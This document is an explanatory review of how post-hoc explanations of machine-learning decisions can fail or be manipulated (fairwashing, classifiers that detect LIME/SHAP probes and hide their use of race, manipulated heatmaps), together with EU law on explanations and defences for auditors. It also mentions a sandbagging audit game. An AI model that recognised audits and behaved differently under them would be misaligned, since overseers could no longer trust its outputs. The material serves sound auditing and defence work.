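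Bordt and colleagues also argue that checking the company's explanations is a poor use of an examiner's time. The examiner must be able to send inputs to the model and see its decisions even to confirm that an explanation has anything to do with the model. With that access, the examiner could measure discrimination directly.

One can accept most of these criticisms without concluding that post-hoc explanations are useless. Even if a model has no single true reason for a decision, some explanations of it are false. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided by race alone, and a LIME explanation that gave race a coefficient of 0.0 was wrong on any reasonable definition. A counterfactual explanation can also be true or false. If a bank writes that it would have approved a loan had the applicant's income been €10,000 higher, anyone who can query the model can check this.

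A regulator could also reduce the company's freedom by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the reference data in advance, but this helps only in part because the company would still choose the model. The argument that explanations are redundant applies to an examiner with access to the model, but not to a refused applicant, who has no such access and may need an explanation to decide whether to complain.

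These replies justify using a company's explanation as a reason to start an investigation, but not as evidence that the model is fair, and Bordt and colleagues are right on that point.

Bordt and colleagues support their warning with laboratory demonstrations, including those of Slack and of Anders, but name no company that has built a model to mislead explanation methods. This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because successful manipulation would be hard to notice. The best documented dispute over a deployed system is about a simpler problem, a company's failure to explain its decision adequately.

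### The Austrian credit case

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by failing to give sufficient reasons why it could not.

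A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the company had to do in practice. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how.

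Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested telling the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't generally exclude access just because it would reveal a trade secret.

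When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation, and the Court was expected to settle the matter. It has since largely done so for automated decisions. The law could still change, because a separate proposal to amend the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR, was under negotiation in April 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

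### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains its own right to an explanation. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems used in education and employment. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt from this right.

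The decision must have legal effects on a person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

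Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect until December 2027. An amendment in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027. It did not change the Act's general starting date (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

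Another provision in the same amendment makes early use of the right seem even less likely. For a high-risk system in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a private employer that adopted a recruitment model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design would have no duty under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

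The GDPR right therefore matters more for now. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86. This is plausible, because the two laws use the same word for a similar purpose, but the judgment interprets only the GDPR. BEUC wants official guidelines under which explanations would help people recognise a breach and complain to a supervisory authority. It warns that the right could become a formality without them.

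### What the legal duties guard against

Neither duty specifically addresses any of the three failures. A person receives an explanation of one decision, and Article 86 does not require a nearly identical applicant to receive a similar explanation, so a company could comply while giving fragile explanations. The article also does not require a randomisation test, although an explanation that did not depend on the trained model could hardly show how the system contributed to a decision.

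The duties offer more protection against deliberate deception. A company that explains a fairer model than the one it uses, or presents a LIME explanation that hides its use of race, has not described the procedure "actually applied". But the customer would first have to discover the deception, which the explanation is designed to prevent. The Court's rule on trade secrets helps because it puts the disputed information before an authority that can compare it with the explanation.

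Article 86 also places its duty on the organisation that uses the system, which may not have built it. A bank that buys a manipulated model could pass on a misleading explanation in good faith.

Counterfactuals suit these laws better than attributions in one respect, because a company's explanation can be shown to be false if the change it describes does not produce the promised result. But the company still chooses which counterfactual to give. With more than 100 true counterfactuals available, it can tell an applicant to ask for a smaller loan and leave out the one that involves gender.

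### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can do much more than a customer, depending on the access available. The table sets out the main tests for each failure.

| Access | Input fragility | Manipulated model | Parameter insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | No test | No test | No test |
| Queries for decisions and explanations | Compare explanations of nearly identical inputs | Measure bias on realistic records, and check explanations against decisions | Test the same explanation method on another network |
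| The model's weights | Search for the small change that alters the explanation most | Examine behaviour away from real data, and try other explanation methods | Randomise the weights and compare |
| Training data, code and records | Retrain and see whether the explanations become steadier | Look for code that detects artificial inputs, and build an unaltered model for comparison | Retrain on shuffled labels |

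*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the model. It lists as one advantage that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the company can recognise the auditor and give it different answers. A classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built also gives harmless answers to artificial records, whoever sends them. The auditor should therefore use records of real people, or realistic ones, and compare some of the answers with decisions the company has made.

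*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests whether auditors can detect doctored answers by looking for inconsistencies in the data available to them. In experiments with census income data, a simulated company altered its answers until the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable results was at least 80% of the other group's. The test detected the manipulation 80% of the time when the company changed answers at random, 70% when it used positive discrimination and 57% when it shifted the scores.

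The test detected score shifting less often than positive discrimination, even though score shifting required changing more answers (a manipulation rate of 54%, compared with 32%). These results concern false decisions given to an auditor, so they don't show how well the test would detect a false explanation of true decisions.

With that second kind of fairwashing, an auditor can easily find mismatches between the explanation and the model. The rule list that Aïvodji and colleagues presented in 2019 as an explanation of an income model disagreed with about 9% of the model's decisions, so an auditor who checked 50 decisions chosen at random would have an over 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch. But a mismatch is weak evidence of fairwashing, because an honest summary of a complicated model would also disagree with some of the model's decisions.

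*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading summaries can also make a model look fair on decisions that were not used to build them, and can transfer to other models. It concludes that detection will be difficult in practice, and instead measures the opportunity for deception by calculating how fair or unfair a summary can look while still closely matching the model. If that range is wide, the summary a company chooses is weak evidence of fairness, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

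Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. The experiments on the three failures support this. An auditor who can only send queries can't randomise the weights of the company's network, and finding the network's most fragile inputs is much easier with gradients. In Anders and colleagues' example of an invented bank, an auditor could tell from the model's three weights that gender still determined the outcome.

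A deep network is much harder to interpret. In the sandbagging game, auditors with access to the models' activations still classified most of the models wrongly at first. An auditor also has to know that the company handed over the model it actually uses. Comparing the model's outputs with the company's past decisions would expose a crude substitute, but not one that differs from the real model only on rare inputs.

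With the source code, an auditor can check whether the company implemented its explanation method correctly and used sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues accept that this would rule out some kinds of manipulation. The company's records may also show how it selected its reference data, or whether it tried several explanation methods and kept the most flattering one.

Other choices would still be hard to challenge. If two networks predict equally well and the company picks the one with more convenient explanations, an auditor may have no technical grounds for calling the choice wrong. Retraining could show how much the explanations depend on that choice, but the auditor may lack the staff and computing power to retrain a system that a large team developed.

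The amended AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request some of this material. Their requests go through the market surveillance authority and cover documentation that companies create or maintain under the Act. There may be little to request before December 2027, when the main documentation requirements for Annex III systems start to apply.

### Proving which model an explanation came from

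A company may refuse to reveal a model's weights because they are valuable or could expose private data. Cryptography can prove some facts about the model while keeping its weights secret. *ExpProof* (2025) applies this idea to LIME.

The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which hides them but prevents the company from later substituting different ones. It also publishes the network's architecture and LIME's settings, and commits to a random number that helps determine LIME's artificial samples. Without the second commitment, the company could keep redrawing the samples until it got an explanation it liked.

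When a customer submits an input x, the company computes the decision and runs the committed model on LIME's samples. It then returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify, without learning the weights, that the decision came from the committed weights and that the explanation is a valid LIME explanation of the same model.

Proving every step of LIME's calculation would be expensive, so *ExpProof* uses a shortcut. LIME looks for coefficients w that make a penalised error P(w) as small as possible. A related calculation, called the dual problem, gives a value D(v) that can never exceed the smallest possible error. If

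P(w) − D(v) ≤ ε

then the error for w is at most ε above the minimum. The proof can check this gap directly, without retracing how the company found w.

Such a proof stops a company from using one model for its decisions and explaining another. It also stops the company from inventing an explanation or changing LIME's settings for a particular customer. This works only if everyone sees the same commitment and customers check that the proven decision is the one they received.

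But the proof shows only where the explanation came from, so a manipulated model can meet every condition. The company could commit to a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built, and the proof would correctly certify a LIME explanation that hid the classifier's use of race. Since the architecture is public, a separate component for detecting artificial inputs might look suspicious. The company could avoid this by training an ordinary network to behave the same way.

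The proof also does not make an explanation stable, since two nearly identical customers could receive different explanations, each with a valid proof. Proving that a guided backpropagation map came from a particular network would not help either if the map hardly depends on the network's upper layers.

A commitment is more useful when an auditor has examined the weights behind it. The company can then prove to each customer that the decision came from the audited model, so it can't pass the audit with one model and use another afterwards. The customer's protection still depends on whether the auditor would have noticed a manipulated model.

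## Defences and the failure each one answers

A cryptographic proof can show which model an explanation came from, but it can't make the explanation stable or faithful. Researchers have proposed other defences to improve stability and faithfulness, but most address the cause of a single failure and do little about the other two.

### Smoothing the explanation

Input attacks exploit sharp bends in the score function, so one defence is to explain a smoother copy of the network. Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU in the copy with a softplus, whose parameter β sets how gently it curves. The original network still makes the prediction. Lowering β after an attack restored the original heatmap for all six explanation methods they had attacked, and a β of about 1 worked well.

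The model whose score is the larger of two features shows the effect. Its score equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With a softplus instead of the ReLU, the gradient for the first feature is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂)))

and the second feature gets the remainder, so that the two add up to 1.

| Input | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1, 0 | 0.502, 0.498 |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 0, 1 | 0.498, 0.502 |
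| (3.00, 0.00) | 1, 0 | 0.953, 0.047 |

The first two inputs are almost the same, and now their explanations are too. Sharing the credit is reasonable there, because either feature would have been enough. At (3.00, 0.00), however, the second feature gets some credit even though small changes to it don't affect the score. The explanations are now more stable but somewhat less faithful.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, works in a similar way. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its average over noisy copies is the share of copies for which the ReLU is on. That share rises gradually as the input crosses the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU unit and a suitable noise distribution, SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing give the same result. They have no proof for deeper networks, but the heatmaps look alike. Softplus smoothing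 takes less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, both kinds of smoothed map were much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones, though this experimental result doesn't guarantee robustness. Softplus smoothing may also do little for vision transformers, which already use a smooth function in place of the ReLU, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*.

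Another defence is to average the explanations of several methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe a test by Rieger and Hansen in which an attack changed the guided backpropagation map of an image, while the average of three other methods changed much less. The attack targeted only one method, so the test is weak evidence that averaging would resist an attack on the average itself.

### Training a less fragile network

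A developer can also train the network itself to have steadier explanations, usually by adding a penalty to the training objective. Baniecki and Biecek list several versions. One penalises changes in integrated gradients under attack, another penalises an estimate of the score function's curvature, and a third penalises changes in the gradient's direction but ignores its length. Ignoring length makes sense because people usually rescale heatmaps before looking at them.

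These penalties require a lot of computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate that penalising curvature takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and they propose instead raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

Training moves the weights downhill on the error. In a valley with curvature s, a step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If ηs is greater than 2, the distance grows with each step and the weights leave the valley. Training can settle in any valley with a curvature below 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.1 it needs a flatter one, with a curvature below 20.

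This is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas input fragility comes from curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that reducing weight curvature also tends to reduce input curvature, but only under idealised conditions, such as a twice-differentiable error, which rules out an ordinary ReLU network. Their experiments are better evidence for practical use. They trained ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A higher learning rate made gradient-based explanations more robust while needing almost no extra computation and keeping accuracy competitive, although the curvature penalty gave the best accuracy.

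Raising the learning rate often does not make explanations based on a transformer's attention weights more robust. These weights show how much each patch of an image draws on the others, and a softmax normalises them so that they add up to one. A higher learning rate allows attention to concentrate on fewer patches, which lets an attacker shift it more. The gain in robustness returned when Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the normalisation, but they present this as a test of the cause, not a finished remedy.

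Adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its predictions under attack, often gives clearer heatmaps too. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometric reason. For a linear classifier with score z·x, the distance from an image x to the nearest point where the decision changes is

‖x‖ × |cos θ|

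where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient z. Making the classifier more robust means increasing this distance, which turns the gradient towards the image. The heatmap then looks more like the photograph.

In experiments by Etmann and colleagues, the alignment between image and gradient rose on ImageNet as networks became more robust, but levelled off on handwritten digits. A robust network's heatmap may be clear partly because of geometry, so its likeness to the image isn't enough to show that the network has good reasons. The network may also be less accurate, since Etmann and colleagues note that every defence known in 2019 lowered accuracy.

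### Certifying individual pixels

Smoothing and training make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee for each pixel, and their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15.
2. Explain each copy, and label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
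3. Certify a pixel if it is sufficiently clear from the copies that it would get the same label more than 75% of the time. Otherwise, give no verdict.

A certified pixel keeps its label for every change δ to the image whose length, √(Σδᵢ²), is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹(0.75) is the point that exceeds 75% of a standard bell curve. Because the procedure relies on samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It applies to the smoothed map of labels, not to the original heatmap.

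A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of one brightness level out of 255 in about 650 of the 150,528 values in a colour image. Shifting every value by 8 levels, the limit in the first attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, produces a change of length about 12, or 120 times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover attacks of that size.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. They used only 100 images because the sampling takes a lot of computation. For explanations at the level of input pixels, they could certify the most pixels for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the network's output changes, and the second most for LRP. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost none for gradient maps, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

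They also arranged photographs of four different classes in a grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the right photograph. RISE and LRP did well on this test too. But when they computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at ResNet-18's last spatial layer, the maps showed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. They could certify a large share of the pixels in these maps, yet the maps located the right photograph no better than chance.

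In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier certificates depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative to be informative. They propose a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and estimate it by sampling, which works for any attribution method. They found that mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability.

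### Projecting explanations onto real data

A developer who manipulates a model exploits its behaviour off the data manifold, so defences against manipulation try to keep that behaviour out of the explanation. For gradient-based methods, Anders and colleagues do this with tangent-space projection. At each input, they remove the part of the explanation that points away from the manifold and keep the part that points along it. Two models with the same outputs on all real data must have the same slopes along the manifold, so their projected gradients are identical.

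In practice nobody knows the manifold exactly. For handwritten digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. The images in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used it to find the directions in which realistic images vary. That took about 48 hours on four P100 graphics processors. They left ImageNet to future work because it would be difficult and computationally demanding.

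After projection, the heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar, and the number 42 that the manipulation had drawn in the heatmaps largely disappeared. The maps were also less noisy, because projection removes slopes that training never determined. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to manipulate the projected explanations directly, which worked much less well than manipulating ordinary ones.

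The projection's accuracy depends on the data used to estimate the manifold. A company that chooses the training images also influences that estimate, so an auditor should collect or check the data independently.

### Sampling closer to real data

LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that recognised these inputs and gave harmless answers to them. One defence is to make the inputs more realistic, so that a manipulated model can't recognise them. Baniecki and Biecek describe several ways to do this. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw SHAP's samples from the neighbourhood of the case being explained. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja train data generators to produce realistic samples for both methods. Shrotri and colleagues let the user rule out impossible combinations of features. They also compare LIME's explanations with and without these limits,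 because a large difference can reveal a manipulated classifier.

Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the manipulation. They use each input's nearest neighbours to score how unusual it is for its predicted class, then compare the scores of real and artificial inputs. This can expose an attack, and removing the unusual inputs partly restores the correct explanation. All these methods reduced the effect of the known attack, but a developer with a better detector of artificial inputs might still succeed.

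*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tested how the detector's quality affects SHAP and LIME. Quality was measured by F1, which reaches 1 when a detector finds every artificial input and raises no false alarms. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, SHAP began to fail at an F1 of about 0.5 and got gradually worse as F1 rose. LIME did not fail until F1 reached about 0.75, and then it failed abruptly.

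Chauhan and colleagues therefore multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP scores. The combined explanation stayed accurate until an F1 of about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME. But they used detectors built to recognise samples from either LIME or SHAP, not both. They acknowledge this gap, and a developer who expected the combination would presumably train a detector to recognise both. Multiplying also can't recover a feature that both methods score as zero, and it turns two negative scores into a positive one.

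### Explaining only the decisions on record

A more radical approach sends the model no artificial inputs at all. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, ask how much knowing a feature's value helps to predict the model's decision. They approximate the model C by

C(x) ≈ F(Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

where G is the best guess with no information about the case, and F converts the total into a probability. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) measures how far the guess should move on learning the value of feature j, and serves as its importance score. During fitting, the software hides random sets of features, so that the remaining scores have to give a reasonable guess by themselves. Fitting needs only a set of real cases and the model's recorded decisions.

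*Rule of Thumb* explanations were tested on ten versions of Slack and colleagues' manipulated classifiers. They ranked race or gender first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in 100% of cases in six. LIME and SHAP ranked race or gender first in at most 5% of cases in all but one experiment.

The method is also fast once fitted. For a language model that predicted the outcomes of court appeals, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds on ordinary hardware, and each later one took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation.

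However, a feature can help to predict a decision without influencing it. Suppose an honest bank decides on income alone, and women in its data earn less than men. Gender helps to predict who gets a loan, so it receives some importance even though the model doesn't use it. The formula also adds up one score per feature, so it can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a model approves people who have exactly one of two unrelated characteristics, and half of all people have each. Neither characteristic helps to predict the decision by itself, so both score about zero.

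*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, applies the same idea to checking other methods' explanations. Its test, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision from the decisions in those cases. An explanation scores higher the more often these predictions are correct.

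In the AXE paper's tests, AXE detected every misleading LIME and SHAP explanation. Many older measures change the features an explanation ranks highest and record how much the model's output changes. Like LIME and SHAP, these measures rely on artificial inputs, so a manipulated model can also distort their results.

Rawal and colleagues derive AXE from three principles. An explanation should depend on the case, should depend on the model, and should not depend on how the model behaves off the data manifold. The second principle rules out parameter insensitivity, and the third rules out the usual way of manipulating models. None of the three requires stability, and the first is a reason to avoid any measure that always rewards an unchanging explanation.

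The results for AXE and *Rule of Thumb* come from an easy test, because these classifiers classified real cases by race or gender alone, and a partial bias would be harder to catch.

Neither method stops a company from providing a summary of a fairer model than the one it uses. An auditor can compare how well the summary matches the real decisions for different groups. A large gap between groups can suggest fairwashing, but any imperfect summary will show some gap. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that detection can't eliminate fairwashing.

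### Replacing an insensitive method

No similar defence exists for parameter insensitivity. If a method returns the same map for a trained and a random network, averaging the map over noisy copies of the input or projecting it onto real data still gives the same result for both. Retraining doesn't help either, because the method discards what the upper layers learned.

The remedy for insensitivity to parameters is to use a method that depends on the weights, such as plain gradients or Grad-CAM. Neither needs more computing power than guided backpropagation. For LRP, it may be enough to switch from a rule that passes back only positive contributions to one that also passes back negative ones.

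### Trying each defence on the other failures

Heo and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects against model manipulation. They adversarially trained a ResNet50, then continued that training while altering the network so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the frame of every picture. The manipulation worked, and the network stayed as accurate as before on both ordinary and attacked photographs. Robust predictions therefore did not prevent the manipulation, even combined with an explanation method that passes the randomisation tests, as Grad-CAM does.

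They also tested whether adding noise to the weights would expose or undo a manipulation. As the noise increased, the original and altered networks lost accuracy similarly, and the altered heatmaps remained misleading.

SmoothGrad held up better because it averages the slope over a whole neighbourhood of inputs, and that average is harder to change without affecting predictions than the slope at one point. Heo and colleagues altered a VGG19 network to make its gradient maps highlight the frame. By the time the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong, top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs for which the right class is among the network's first five choices) had fallen by about 10 percentage points, compared with about one point for their other manipulations. An overseer who knows how well such networks normally perform would probably notice a 10-point drop.

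Smoothing gives some protection against both kinds of attack, but the evidence comes from one network and one manipulation, and the training targeted plain gradients. A developer who trained against SmoothGrad directly might lose less accuracy. Integrated gradients also averages over many points, but Anders and colleagues manipulated it successfully on small images.

The invented bank example shows that a stable explanation proves little. The altered model gives gender a weight of 0.9, income 400.1 and tax −1,000, and still refuses every woman. Each of the three failures suggests a check on the model's gradient explanation.

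A small change to the input does not alter the explanation, because the model is linear and its gradient is the same for every applicant. Smoothing therefore has no effect, and a certificate that tax is the most important feature would hold at any radius.

The explanation depends completely on the weights because it consists of them. If a tester replaces the weights with random numbers, those numbers become the new explanation.

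**Does the explanation survive projection onto real data?** No. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − tax = 0, so the direction n = (0, 0.4, −1) leads straight off the data. Projection removes the part of the gradient w that points along n:

w − (w·n / n·n) × n

For the altered model, w·n is 1,160.04 and n·n is 1.16, so the formula subtracts about 1,000.034 times n. The result, roughly (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), is exactly the same as for the original model. Gender now makes up 88% of the explanation, up from 0.06%.

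The last check depends on using the right surface, which here contains applicants of both sexes. An auditor who estimated it from a woman's nearest neighbours might find only other women. Gender doesn't vary among them, so the estimate could leave out the gender direction and hide the discrimination again. AXE would avoid this problem. If men and women in the data have similar incomes, tax alone predicts the bank's decisions about as well as a coin toss, while gender predicts all of them.

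At the opposite extreme, a method that returned the same heatmap for every picture and network would have every pixel certified. The near-constant maps that Anani and colleagues could easily certify come close to this. A company that reports only the stability of its explanations could therefore get a perfect score with a method that explains nothing.

### What an overseer should ask

The table shows how well each defence addresses each failure. Where no experiment has tested a defence against a failure, but the result follows from how the defence works, the table gives that result.

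| Defence | Input fragility | Manipulated model | Parameter insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus smoothing | Helps | Untested on networks; no effect on the loan model | Does not help |
| SmoothGrad | Helps | Partly, in one experiment | Does not help |
| Training for stable attributions | Helps, less so for attention maps | Does not help, since the developer controls the training | Does not help |
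| Pixel-level certification | Helps, for very small changes | Does not help | Does not help |
| Tangent-space projection | Untested | Helps, on small images | Does not help |
| Sampling closer to real data | Untested | Partly, for LIME and SHAP | Untested |
| Multiplying LIME by SHAP | Untested | Partly, until the detector is good | Untested |
| *Rule of Thumb* and AXE | Untested | Helps, in simple cases | Untested |
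| Replacing the explanation method | Partly, if the new method is steadier | Does not help by itself | Helps |

Some attacks have no clear defence. Baniecki and Biecek list backdoors and poisoned data among them, along with attacks on explanations of language models.

An overseer should first test whether the explanation method depends on what the network learned, because no other defence can fix a method that doesn't. The overseer can run this test without the company's cooperation if a public network with a similar architecture is available.

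The right defence against input fragility depends on how far the input can be trusted. A hospital that takes its own scans has little reason to fear a deliberate attack, but ordinary noise can still change a heatmap. The hospital can generate heatmaps for several slightly different versions of a scan and rely only on the regions that stay highlighted. An insurer that receives photographs from claimants has more reason to fear an attack, so it should use a smoothed explanation method and test it against deliberate attacks as well as noise.

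If the company that built the model benefits from a favourable explanation, more stable heatmaps don't make the explanation trustworthy. The overseer needs records of the model's real decisions, from a source the company doesn't control, to check whether the features in the explanation predict them. A hospital that bought its network from an outside supplier should also ask whether the supplier can be trusted, even if the hospital took every scan itself.
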